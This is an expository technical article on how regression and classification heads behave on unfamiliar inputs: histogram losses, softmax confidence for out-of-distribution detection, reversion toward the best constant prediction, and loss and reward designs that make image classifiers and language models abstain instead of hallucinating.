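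The first experiment used sine curves to compare a head trained with squared error to one trained with the histogram loss, using the best of five learning rates for each. Both learned more slowly as the wave's frequency rose, but the squared-error head slowed down much more. Raising the whole curve by 10 units also slowed the squared-error head but had no effect on the other. Error was measured on the 500 training points, so the results show how fast each head learned but not what it predicts between those points.

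On four real datasets, the histogram loss usually had a lower average absolute error than squared error. For locating a slice within a patient's CT scan, its error was 0.098, compared with 0.176 for squared error. Their root mean squared errors, which give large misses more weight, were about equal, at 0.274 for the histogram loss and 0.267 for squared error. The usual binned head, which puts the whole target in one bin, did worse than squared error, with an average absolute error of 0.335. Dividing each target between the two nearest bins so that its mean was exact reduced this to 0.103, so most of the usual binned head's extra error on this dataset came from rounding.

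A popular explanation for such gains is that predicting a whole distribution forces the network to learn better features. Imani and colleagues tested this by swapping features between the two kinds of network. The table shows the average absolute error on the CT data.

| Features | Squared error | Histogram loss |
|---|---|---|
| Learned with its own head | 0.176 | 0.098 |
| Taken from the other network and frozen | 2.537 | 0.187 |
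| Taken from the other network, then trained further | 0.185 | 0.101 |
| Random and frozen | 9.305 | 2.727 |

Training with squared error did not benefit from starting with the histogram network's features, and adding the histogram as a second task for a point head didn't help either. The histogram loss reduced its training error much faster and had steadier gradients, so Imani and colleagues attribute its advantage to easier optimisation. The rows with frozen features don't compare the heads evenly, because a point head can form only one weighted sum of the features, while a binned head forms 100 and combines them through a softmax. The binned head can therefore represent curves that the point head can't. A network with a softmax layer trained on squared error reduced the CT error to 0.105, close to the histogram loss, but it did worse than the histogram loss on the other three datasets.

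A mixture head scored 0.153 on the CT data, so the ability to represent several modes doesn't explain the result. The histogram loss was also less sensitive than squared error to errors in the training targets and to small changes in the input. But Imani and colleagues split each of the four datasets at random, so the test inputs resembled the training inputs. Their results are not evidence that a binned head does better far from the training data, where its softmax tends to put nearly all the probability on one bin.

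This loss is a natural fit for reinforcement learning, where a value function estimates the total future reward an agent can expect from its current situation. These totals can be far from zero and can change abruptly between similar situations, the two conditions under which training with squared error was slow on the sine curves. In 2024, Farebrother and colleagues trained value functions by classification, using the same smoothed bins. Imani and colleagues tried the loss on value prediction for 58 Atari games and on time series, and found that one fixed set of bin and smoothing settings worked well across their experiments.

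### Giving the bins an order

Smoothing the targets also gives the network information about which bins are neighbours, which an ordinary binned head lacks. Suppose there are five bins and the answer is in bin 3. One network puts 0.8 on bin 4, another puts 0.8 on bin 5, and each puts 0.05 on every other bin. Ordinary cross-entropy gives both a loss of 3.00, although the first network's prediction is closer. If the target instead gives 0.6 to bin 3 and 0.2 to each of its neighbours, the first network's loss falls to 2.44 and the second's stays at 3.00.

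In Song and Bahri's theorem, the error from noise grows with the number of bins because each bin receives fewer examples. Smoothing may also explain why Imani and colleagues saw no overfitting when they added bins while keeping the width of the smoothing fixed. With smoothing, each example contributes to several bins, so narrower bins are not left with so little data.

Song and Bahri's digit-by-digit head only partly restores the order of the values. For example, 0.499 and 0.500 are almost equal, but every digit after the decimal point differs. If the correct first decimal digit is 4, cross-entropy penalizes probability placed on 5 as much as probability placed on 9. The network has to learn from examples that 0.499 is next to 0.500, and in a sparse region it may have seen neither. Song and Bahri tested their head with very few training examples, which is a different problem from handling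 inputs unlike any in the training data.

Gillman and colleagues build the order of the bins into the output head. The last layer of their Fourier head outputs the coefficients of a limited number of sine and cosine waves, which add up to a smooth curve over the whole range. The head computes each bin's probability from that curve, so neighbouring bins get similar probabilities even if one of them never occurred in training. Using more waves permits sharper peaks but also lets the head reproduce more of the noise in the training set. With too few waves, the head can merge two correct answers into one peak centred between them, as a single Gaussian does. For example, if the fastest wave completes five cycles across 100 bins, each cycle takes 20 bins, and answers only five bins apart merge.

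## Measurements of trained networks on shifted images and text

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 1 as almost any input is scaled up without limit. Yet classifiers are usually less confident about unfamiliar real images than about familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, uses this tendency to flag an input as unfamiliar when the largest softmax probability is low. The method requires no additions to the network.

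Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, which here is the chance that an unfamiliar input gets lower confidence than a familiar one. Guessing scores 50%. Pearce and colleagues list the baseline's original scores as 96% for CIFAR-10, 90% for CIFAR-100, 91% for handwritten digits and 94% for film reviews. Across more datasets and architectures, they found scores from 75% to 99%. Methods designed to measure uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 points. In one comparison, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar data, plain softmax scored 93.0% and an ensemble scored 97.7%.

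The difference was much larger for a network trained partly on deliberately ambiguous digits. Softmax scored 84.0%, and the best purpose-built method scored 99.8%. The network had correctly learned to assign low confidence to many familiar images, so low confidence was a weaker sign that an image was unfamiliar.

### Why confidence often falls

Leaving out the constant term, the softmax score of class $i$ is the product of that class's weight vector $w_i$ and the features:

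$$o_i=w_i^\top\phi(x)=\|w_i\|\,\|\phi(x)\|\cos\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two vectors. Confidence therefore depends on the feature vector's length and on how closely it aligns with one class's weight vector. Pearce and colleagues identify two tendencies of ordinary training, one in the head's weight vectors and one in the features the head receives, that together lower confidence on unfamiliar images.

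The trained networks examined had weight vectors of similar length that pointed about as far apart as possible, which for three classes means 120 degrees. Suppose each weight vector has length 1. A feature vector of length 6 that points in the same direction as one class's weight vector gives scores of 6, −3 and −3, and a confidence of 0.9998. If its length shrinks to 1, the confidence falls to 0.69. If it keeps its length but points midway between two classes' weight vectors, each of those classes gets a confidence of 0.50.

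When the class weight vectors are unevenly spaced, features that point less directly at any class can get higher confidence. For example, with weight vectors (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0), features of (1, 0) point straight at the third class and get a confidence of 0.665. Features of (0.9, −0.44) have almost the same length and point less directly at any class, but get a confidence of about 0.70.

To test whether the arrangement of the head's weights matters in practice, Pearce and colleagues froze them in several configurations and trained the rest of a small network on three kinds of handwritten digit. All the versions classified about 99.5% of new digits correctly, so accuracy on familiar data did not predict how the heads would differ on unfamiliar data. Only the evenly spread weights, and weights that could train freely, gave a high AUROC when the unfamiliar images were photographs of clothing.

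The features matter too, because training pushes a network to keep what distinguishes the classes and discard the rest. A network trained to classify digits develops units that respond to particular strokes and loops. A photograph of a shirt contains few of these patterns, and rarely in the combinations that form a digit, so its feature vector tends to be short or point in an unusual direction.

Pearce and colleagues tested this filtering on a network trained on black-and-white digits of 9 by 9 pixels. They gave it more than 100 million random patterns of the same size and kept those with the highest confidence for each class. The selected patterns were noisy but had recognisable features of the digits. In a separate test, adding layers kept improving the detection of unfamiliar images well after accuracy had stopped rising, which suggests that deeper networks filter more strongly.

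### When different images produce the same features

Confidence can stay high on an unfamiliar image because the softmax assigns high confidence to features unlike those seen in training, or because the image has the same features as a familiar one. In the second case, no head that receives only those features can distinguish the images. In an example from Pearce and colleagues, a network trained to classify clothing consistently labelled handwritten digits as ankle boots with high confidence, because the digits and boots produced similar features.

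They estimated the size of each problem by replacing the softmax score with a density model, a sum of bell curves fitted to the training features. They attributed any improvement to faults in the softmax score and the remaining error to overlapping features. The table gives results for an 18-layer network trained on each of five datasets and tested against the other four. The softmax score here is the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes.

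| Training images | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, density | Points lost to the softmax | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Clothing | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

On average, overlap caused larger losses than the softmax did, though the softmax caused larger losses for digits and clothing. The softmax losses come both from extrapolating to high confidence and from confusing unfamiliar images with ambiguous familiar ones, so extrapolation alone accounts for at most 4.2 points. The estimate of overlap depends on the density model, since any error in fitting the bell curves counts as overlap.

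Networks first trained on a large general collection of photographs did far better, with an average AUROC of 99.5% for the softmax and 100.0% for the density model, which left almost no overlap. Richer features probably account for much of the gain. But the comparison also changed the architecture and the images, and satellite photographs, pets, flowers and bean leaves may be easier to tell apart than CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

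### The best constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose a more general pattern, which covers regression as well as classification. As high-dimensional inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend to move toward one constant value. That value is often close to the best constant prediction, the single output that minimises the average training loss if the network has to ignore its input:

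$$c^*=\arg\min_c\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(c,y_i)$$

Under cross-entropy, a constant output $q$ has an average loss of $-\sum_k p_k\ln q_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of training examples in class $k$. This loss is lowest when $q$ equals $p$. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction gives each class a probability of 0.1. If 90% of the training examples belong to one class, it gives that class 0.9. A medical classifier trained mostly on healthy patients could therefore revert to predicting "healthy" with high confidence on a scan unlike any it has seen.

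For squared error, setting the derivative to zero gives the average of all the training answers. For a Gaussian head, the best constant mean is the same average, and the best constant variance is the overall variance of the training answers. This variance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb E[y\mid x]\big)$$

Suppose prices have a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars among houses with the same description, and the average prices for different descriptions have a standard deviation of 100,000 dollars. The best constant width is then about 102,000 dollars, roughly five times the width that suits any particular house.

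Kang and colleagues tested only those three losses, but the same calculation gives a default for the other heads:

| Head or loss | Best constant prediction |
|---|---|
| Point head, squared error | average training answer |
| Point head, absolute error | median training answer |
| Gaussian head | overall mean and variance |
| Softmax over classes | share of each class |
| Binned head | histogram of all training answers |
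| Mixture head | closest fit to the distribution of all training answers |
| Flow head | random draws from the distribution of all training answers |

A point head's default can fall in a gap between the outputs seen in training. For example, if half of all drivers pass obstacles on the left and half on the right, the average steering angle lies between the angles that drivers chose. A binned head would default to equal probabilities for left and right.

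### Measuring the distance from the default

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions. The shifted images included artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, sketches and artistic versions of photographed objects, clip art in place of product photographs, and new subclasses of familiar classes. The shifted text was Amazon reviews by new groups of customers. Networks with softmax heads predicted classes, and networks with Gaussian heads predicted numbers from images of skin lesions and faces. Networks trained with squared error predicted the reward for naming each class or abstaining, and the researchers also used these networks to study cautious decisions.

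To measure how far a test set had shifted, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training set. Their score is the average probability that this classifier assigns to the correct source for the test examples. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. A high score does not always mean that the test set is harder to classify. A test set containing only the red cars from a varied training set would get a high score, although a network could classify those cars well.

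For heads that output a distribution, the distance between the prediction and the best constant was measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With ten equally common classes, a prediction that gives one class 0.99 and splits the rest equally among the others is 2.22 from the constant, and one that gives it 0.5 is 0.51 away. For squared error, the measure was the squared distance between the two outputs. Both measures are averages over a whole test set, and averages from different sets are comparable only if the sets contain a similar mix of answers.

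The distance generally fell as the shift increased, across all three losses, images and text, and both convolutional networks and transformers. In another test, Gaussian heads predicted larger variances as the researchers rotated digits or added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. A softmax's confidence falls whenever its scores shrink, whatever the class frequencies are, but smaller outputs alone can't explain the Gaussian heads' rising variances.

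The text result is harder to interpret because, to enlarge the shift, the researchers kept only the Amazon reviews that the classifier got wrong. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar text, so this selection probably exaggerated the movement toward the default.

A prediction can also move toward a constant and remain far from it. In *SLOVA*, Wójcik, Grela and colleagues (2022) measured the average confidence of a softmax network trained on CIFAR-10, where the best constant prediction has a confidence of 0.1. The average was 0.80 on house numbers and 0.86 on photographs from ImageNet. A confidence of 0.80 may be low enough to raise the AUROC, but it would still badly mislead someone who read it as the chance of a correct answer.

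### Why the default appears

Kang and colleagues propose a mechanism that starts with how each layer multiplies its features by weights and then adds constants called biases. After training, a layer's weights often respond strongly to only a few directions in feature space. For example, a unit with weights (3, 0) turns the features (2, 0) into a weighted sum of 6. The features (0, 2) have the same length, but their weighted sum is 0, so only the bias is left.

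As the shift increased in tests of a small digit network and a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network, a smaller part of the features lay in the directions to which the next layer's weights responded most strongly. The weighted sums in the later layers shrank, and the effect grew from layer to layer. A 50-layer network trained on ImageNet showed the same trends when tested on sketches and artistic renderings.

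They then calculated what the networks would output if the features at a late layer contributed nothing. With only the biases passed through the rest of the network, the output was close to the best constant prediction for both cross-entropy and squared error. The biases therefore largely determine the output on unfamiliar inputs and keep it near that constant.

#### What the theorem assumes

The supporting theorem covers a simpler case, with two classes, ReLU units, no biases, and inputs of length at most 1. Training uses an exponential loss and infinitely small steps, and ends with every training example classified correctly by some margin. The network also has to be deeper and wider than another network that could classify the examples this way.

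Under these assumptions, earlier results show that training favours the smallest weights that achieve a given margin. In a sufficiently deep and wide network, each layer then responds almost entirely to one direction. Kang and colleagues prove that the network's output for unfamiliar inputs is small on average if their features have only a small component along that direction in even one layer. They also prove that the features of familiar inputs must be large enough to produce the required margin.

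The researchers hypothesize that unfamiliar inputs miss the important direction, because training never adjusts the weights to such inputs. Their measurements support this hypothesis, which the theorem does not prove.

A separate result adds one bias to the last layer. Label the classes +1 and −1, and consider the training examples closest to the boundary between them. The learned bias is proportional to the sum of these examples' labels. For comparison, if a share $p$ of all the training examples is positive, the best constant for the exponential loss minimises

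$$p\,e^{-b}+(1-p)\,e^{b}$$

and is therefore $b=\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the examples near the boundary have the same mix of classes as the whole dataset, the learned bias and the best constant have the same sign, and both are zero for balanced classes. The examples near the boundary could have a different mix, though, and the bias would then favour the wrong class.

#### Inputs that do not revert

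Adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause errors, produced the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The adversarial handwritten digits that Kang and colleagues made had a higher shift score than ordinary digits, but the network's predictions for them were farther from the best constant and their features were larger at every layer. The attack may work by pushing the features in the directions that the weights amplify most.

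Reversion can fail even without an adversarial attack. A Gaussian head trained to estimate age from photographs of faces reverted on blurred images but not on images with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. As the noise increased, the features grew and the predicted ages rose. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If this is right, reversion depends on whether an unfamiliar image happens to contain patterns that mattered in training, which a measure of how unusual the image looks can't determine.

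### One-vs-all heads

A softmax depends only on the differences between its scores, so it can't express that every class is unlikely. Scores of −2, −6 and −6 give the leading class a probability of 0.96, exactly as scores of 10, 6 and 6 would. A one-vs-all head instead asks a separate yes-or-no question about each class:

$$\hat p_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-o_k}}$$

With scores of −2, −6 and −6, a head with a separate sigmoid for each class gives a largest probability of 0.12. Each sigmoid answers a yes-or-no question about its class, and the loss is the sum of their cross-entropies. The best constant answer to each question is the share of training examples in that class, so with ten balanced classes this head has the same default as a softmax, 0.1 for each class. Any advantage over a softmax must come from how the scores behave as the predictions move toward that default.

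Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, compared the two heads with the same architectures. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the one-vs-all head was about as accurate as the softmax and better calibrated, particularly when the corruption was severe. Its advantage in detecting unfamiliar images depended on the training data:

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, one-vs-all |
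|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.733 | 0.845 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.703 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.800 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.642 | 0.670 |

The large gains on CIFAR-10 may be partly due to a weak baseline. Four other papers in Pearce and colleagues' list report softmax scores of 0.90 to 0.93 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, about as high as the one-vs-all score here. Differences in architecture and training changed the softmax score by as much as switching the head did.

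Padhy and colleagues also tried a version that bases each class's probability on the distance between the features and a learned centre for that class. It had the best calibration on the corrupted CIFAR images, but an AUROC of only 0.619 for separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. These results are compatible because the head gave low confidence to familiar images that it misclassified as well as to unfamiliar images. That helps a user who wants to reject likely errors, but it lowers the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

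On a set of written requests to a digital assistant, an ordinary one-vs-all head performed about the same as a softmax head, with an accuracy of 90.7% against 90.2% and a calibration error of 0.078 against 0.079. At high confidence, the one-vs-all head distinguished poorly between requests the assistant could handle and those it couldn't.

Far from the training data, a one-vs-all head can become overconfident, as a softmax can. Wójcik and colleagues note that as an input to a ReLU network moves away in a fixed direction, each class's score eventually changes linearly, so each probability tends to 0 or 1. The confidence stays low only if every probability tends to 0. If each were equally likely to tend to 0 or 1, independently of the others, all ten probabilities in a ten-class problem would tend to 0 in about one direction in a thousand.

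Their remedy combines the answers into the probability that class $k$ is right and every other class is wrong:

$$\hat p_k\prod_{j\ne k}(1-\hat p_j)$$

If three classes have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary confidence is 0.9, but the new score, the largest product, is 0.16. Far from the training data, the new score approaches 1 only when exactly one class's probability does. Under the same coin-flip assumption, this happens in about 1% of directions for ten classes. Wójcik and colleagues give about 0.1%, which is the chance for one particular class. The coin-flip assumption is doubtful because training pushes each of the ten outputs toward "no" on nine out of ten examples.

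The new score lowered the average confidence of a CIFAR-10 network from 0.80 to 0.64 on house numbers and from 0.86 to 0.18 on ImageNet photographs. The network's classification error was 7.7% with the new score and 8.9% with the softmax. Part of the drop in confidence may come from a final calibration step, which used random noise images labelled as belonging to no class, rather than from the change of head.

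### When predictions diverge and when they revert

Rocha and colleagues discuss both divergence and reversion, and conclude that each result is correct in its own setting. They claim divergence only for regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, and contrast these with the high-dimensional networks that revert.

The range of the inputs explains much of the difference. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles every score. The networks in Kang and colleagues' main theorem have this property, so their outputs would also grow without limit if the inputs could. The theorem excludes this by requiring every input to have a length below 1. Photographs are similarly restricted because pixel values have a maximum.

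The number of input dimensions also matters. With a single input, data can leave the training range only by an increase or decrease in a quantity that the network already uses. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and a random change of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/55 along any given direction. Most such changes therefore hardly affect the few directions that the later layers use. Pearce and colleagues add that a network with two inputs has little opportunity to extract features, so it has no way to filter unfamiliar inputs. They argue that this makes the familiar two-dimensional plots of rising confidence misleading.

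However, even when the input has many dimensions, the argument about divergence applies if one of them is unbounded, such as the date in Hoffmann and Klein's Alzheimer's network.

Normalisation can keep the features from growing, and Rocha and colleagues count it among the reasons for reversion. But Kang and colleagues found similar trends in otherwise identical networks trained with layer normalisation, batch normalisation and neither, so normalisation isn't necessary for reversion on these images. A bounded output doesn't ensure reversion either, because a softmax can still give the wrong class a probability close to 1.

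A prediction can also level off at a value other than the best constant. Rocha and colleagues trained sigmoid networks on $x^2$, and the predictions levelled off near 20 and 23, although the average training answer for evenly spaced inputs between −3 and 3 is about 3. The plateaus depended on which hidden units were still active at each end.

Rocha and colleagues warn that reversion can be more dangerous than divergence, because a plausible constant arouses less suspicion than a visibly diverging value. If a point head predicts a price of −100,000 dollars for a castle, the failure is obvious, but nobody may notice if it reverts to the average suburban price of 300,000 dollars. A Gaussian head that reverts also widens its error bars, and a softmax trained on balanced classes becomes less confident, but a point head's output doesn't show that it has stopped using the input.

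### Larger models

Softmax confidence remains an unreliable way to detect unfamiliar inputs, even in larger networks trained on broader data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested 14 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers with up-to-date pretraining. When each threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

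Larger size and pretraining lowered the rate. On one set of unfamiliar images chosen for ImageNet models, an 18-layer convolutional network let 83% of the images through. The best model, the largest transformer trained with the DINOv2 method, still let 56% through. The paper also reports very high rates for BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

Such rates can occur even when the AUROC is respectable. Accepting 95% of familiar images requires a confidence threshold low enough to include difficult ones, and many unfamiliar images are above that threshold. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports both measures for an ImageNet classifier tested on four other collections. Softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 82.0%, but accepted 59.9% of the unfamiliar images.

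Using the largest raw score instead of the largest probability raised the AUROC to 88.2% and lowered the share of unfamiliar images accepted to 53.4%. Classification accuracy was the same, since only the detection score changed. The raw score keeps information that the softmax discards. For example, scores of 10, 6 and 6 give the same probabilities as scores of −2, −6 and −6, but the largest scores are 10 and −2. On photographs of plants and animals, however, using the raw score increased the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 40.9% to 60.9%.

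Specialised classifiers show an even wider range. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) trained models, each on one kind of image, and tested them on images from other domains. The table compares the AUROC of softmax confidence with that of a method that measures the distance between an image's features and the clusters of training features.

| Training images | Softmax confidence | Distance between features |
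|---|---|---|
| Colon | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Satellite | 94.8 | 98.3 |
| Food | 79.4 | 86.4 |
| Tissue | 72.7 | 99.9 |
| Rock | 56.3 | 78.3 |

For tissue, the features separated familiar from unfamiliar images almost perfectly, so nearly all of the softmax's error came from how the head used them. The 27-point gain is far above the 1 to 5 points that Pearce and colleagues found typical. For rocks, both methods did poorly, which suggests overlapping features were part of the problem. A classifier that needs to distinguish only a few kinds of rock may never learn features that would identify a photograph of something else.

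Language models also choose each word or word fragment with a softmax, but users usually see only the resulting text. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested whether the wording of current models' answers warns readers of errors. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% expressed no doubt. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers that did not, and the wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. These results don't show whether the models' softmax probabilities would separate them better.

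*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) provides direct evidence that the probabilities revert to a default. It compared models finetuned on multiple-choice questions. One model was trained on the correct answer to every question. For another, the researchers changed the answers only for questions on unfamiliar subjects, labelling half of them B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached equal probabilities for all the options, while the second model's approached 50% B and 50% C. The default therefore came from the answers attached to unfamiliar training examples.

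## Experiments that change the loss to change the default answer

If unfamiliar inputs push a network toward its best constant prediction, a designer can choose a loss whose best constant prediction leads to a cautious action, such as declining to answer. The network would then become more cautious on unfamiliar inputs without a separate detector for them. Kang and colleagues tried this on images, and later work applied a similar idea to language models.

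### An image classifier that can abstain

In the image task, a program either names the class of a picture or abstains. It earns 1 point for the right class, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. If the chance of being right is $p$, naming a class earns on average

$$p-4(1-p)=5p-4$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 0.8. A program that is right 75% of the time loses a quarter of a point per answer on average, so it would do better to abstain.

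Kang and colleagues trained a network with squared error to predict the reward for every possible action, and the program took the action with the highest predicted reward. With ten equally common classes, naming any one class is right for a tenth of the training images, so its average reward is $0.1-3.6=-3.5$. The average reward for abstaining is 0. A network whose output didn't depend on its input would predict these averages, so the program would always abstain.

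The comparison was an ordinary softmax classifier, whose program always named the most likely class. The program would name one even if the classifier output its best constant prediction, 0.1 for each of the ten classes, which is the most uncertain prediction possible. No training image had "abstain" as its correct label, so nothing in training favored abstaining.

On familiar images from CIFAR-10 and three other datasets, the two methods earned similar rewards. As the images became less familiar, the program that predicted rewards abstained more often, while the classifier almost never did and fell further behind. Under this scoring rule, the average score from always answering falls quickly as accuracy drops, reaching a loss of 2 points per image at 40% accuracy.

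A third method, the oracle, was a softmax classifier that abstained when its confidence was too low. The researchers corrected its confidence using the shifted test images, then calculated the best threshold from the reward rule. A system in use wouldn't have labelled examples of the shift in advance, so the oracle served as an upper limit. The reward-predicting network came much closer to the oracle than to the ordinary classifier.

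However, the comparison changed both the loss and the decision rule. With unlimited data, the reward network would ideally output $5p_k-4$ for class $k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of that class. Choosing the answer with the highest predicted reward therefore means naming a class only if its probability is above 0.8. A softmax classifier with a threshold of 0.8 would ideally make the same choices, but the experiment didn't include one calibrated only on familiar images. Kang and colleagues wanted to show that the default matters, and they write that their method is probably not better than the best existing ones.

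The heads could still differ on unfamiliar images. Suppose the features shrink toward zero, leaving only the constants in the last layer. A reward prediction of 1 is the sum of a constant of −3.5 and a contribution of 4.5 from the features, so it falls to 0 when the features have shrunk by 22%. A softmax whose top score leads each of the nine others by 10 has a confidence of 0.9996, and its features must shrink by 64% before that confidence falls to 0.8. If temperature scaling on familiar images reduces the lead to 5.1, the features need to shrink by only 30%. A well-calibrated softmax with a threshold may therefore provide much of the point head's apparent advantage.

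### Choosing the penalty

Abstaining isn't always the best constant action. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and the most common class makes up a share $q$ of the training data, naming that class every time earns an average of $q-L(1-q)$. This is below zero only if

$$q<\frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 4, the default is to abstain as long as no class exceeds 80% of the data. If 90% of the patients in a set of medical scans are healthy, always answering "healthy" earns 0.5 points on average, so a network that reverts to its best constant answer would label an unfamiliar scan healthy.

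A penalty above 9 would restore the cautious default, but it would also make the program abstain on familiar scans unless it was more than 90% sure. The designer therefore can't set the default and the threshold separately by changing only the penalty. Training on equal numbers of healthy and sick patients would also change the default, but it would distort the predicted probabilities for familiar scans unless the designer corrected them afterwards.

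### Default answers in language models

Language models usually go through pretraining on a large body of text and then finetuning on a smaller set of examples. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, a follow-up with the same lead author as the image experiment, proposes that the unfamiliar examples in finetuning determine the default. If pretraining covered a fact, finetuning can build on associations already in the weights. If it didn't, the model can still lower its loss by learning one blind guess that suits the unfamiliar examples as a group:

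$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\in\text{unfamiliar}}\ell(P,s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is example $i$'s target answer or reward rule. This is again the best constant prediction, but over only part of the training data. It explains why the models that learned B and C as the answers to unfamiliar exam questions reverted to those letters.

The researchers ran a second test with trivia questions. They measured unfamiliarity by drawing 12 answers to each question from the pretrained model, Llama 2 7B, and counting the wrong ones. Then they finetuned three versions:

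| Labels in finetuning | Answers as questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions | more "I don't know" |
| The same share of "I don't know", regardless of familiarity | no change in the rate of "I don't know" |

The last version shows that the abstention labels have to be on the unfamiliar questions, which rules out the simplest explanation, that a model abstains more just because its training data contain more abstentions. All three versions had the same softmax over word fragments and the same loss, so the differences between them can't come from the head.

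Another experiment used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining cost 3 points under one rule and nothing under the other. On exam questions with four options, a random guess earns on average

$$0.25\times2-0.75\times3=-1.75$$

which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As the questions became less familiar, models trained with the first rule guessed more and models trained with the second abstained more. Only the reward for abstaining had changed. This is stronger evidence for the effect of the scoring rule than the image experiment, where several things changed at once.

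#### Longer answers

"I don't know" is a poor default for a biography if the model can get half of it right. The researchers therefore trained models to write biographies and film or book plots using a reward model, a second network that scores each text. Reward models also have defaults, and these ones scored new unfamiliar statements as true if the unfamiliar statements in their training data were all true, and as false if they were all false. A default of "true" is more harmful because training then rewards the writing model for inventing details.

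To get a low default, the researchers trained a conservative reward model on texts written by Llama 2 7B. On subjects that Llama 2's pretraining hardly covered, those texts contained many errors and received low scores. A standard reward model was trained on texts by GPT-3.5, which could contain correct facts that Llama 2 could not check. The table shows what share of the facts in the finished texts were true, on average.

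| Task | Ordinary finetuning | Standard reward model | Conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Plots | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The conservative version wrote at least as many true facts as the ordinary finetuned model, so it did not raise its score just by writing less. It became vaguer on unfamiliar subjects. When asked about the show *Sam and Friends*, the ordinary model invented a small yellow dog, while the conservative one described a series of short films with puppets.

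Some of the gain may come from a difference in training data. The conservative reward model was trained on the same kind of text that it later scored, while the standard one was trained on another model's writing. A fairer comparison would train both on the same texts and change only the scores given to the unfamiliar ones.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

A language model can revert to cautious probabilities and still output a falsehood. If someone asks for the birthday of a person who doesn't appear in the training data, the best constant prediction gives each date a probability of about 1/365. The program that generates text then picks one date, which is wrong about 364 times out of 365.

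Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a lower bound on such errors after pretraining. They assume that the facts follow no pattern, so that nobody could work out one from the others. Let $s$ be the share of the $N$ training examples whose question occurs exactly once, $E$ the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and $\delta$ a measure of miscalibration. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

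$$\text{err}\ge s-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

If 20% of a billion birthday examples occur once, the bound is about 19% minus $\delta$. With a million examples, it is only about 8% minus $\delta$. Cross-entropy tends to keep $\delta$ small, which keeps the probabilities calibrated but also makes these errors hard to avoid. A model could avoid them by always answering "I don't know", but it would be badly calibrated as a model of its training text.

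*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) measures a worse failure, in which the model is confident about people absent from its training data. It compares the loss on their attributes with the loss of a model that has no information about them. For an attribute with ten equally common values, the second loss is 2.30, because that model gives the cautious default of 0.1 to each value. A model that instead puts 0.91 on one value and 0.01 on each of the others has an average loss of 4.15.

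Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, abstaining always earns nothing, while a guess might earn a point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank an unhelpful abstention below a fair answer with factual errors.

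In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same researchers compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column below shows their results under the penalty of 4 from the image experiment.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Average score with a penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −2.87 |
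| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.67 |

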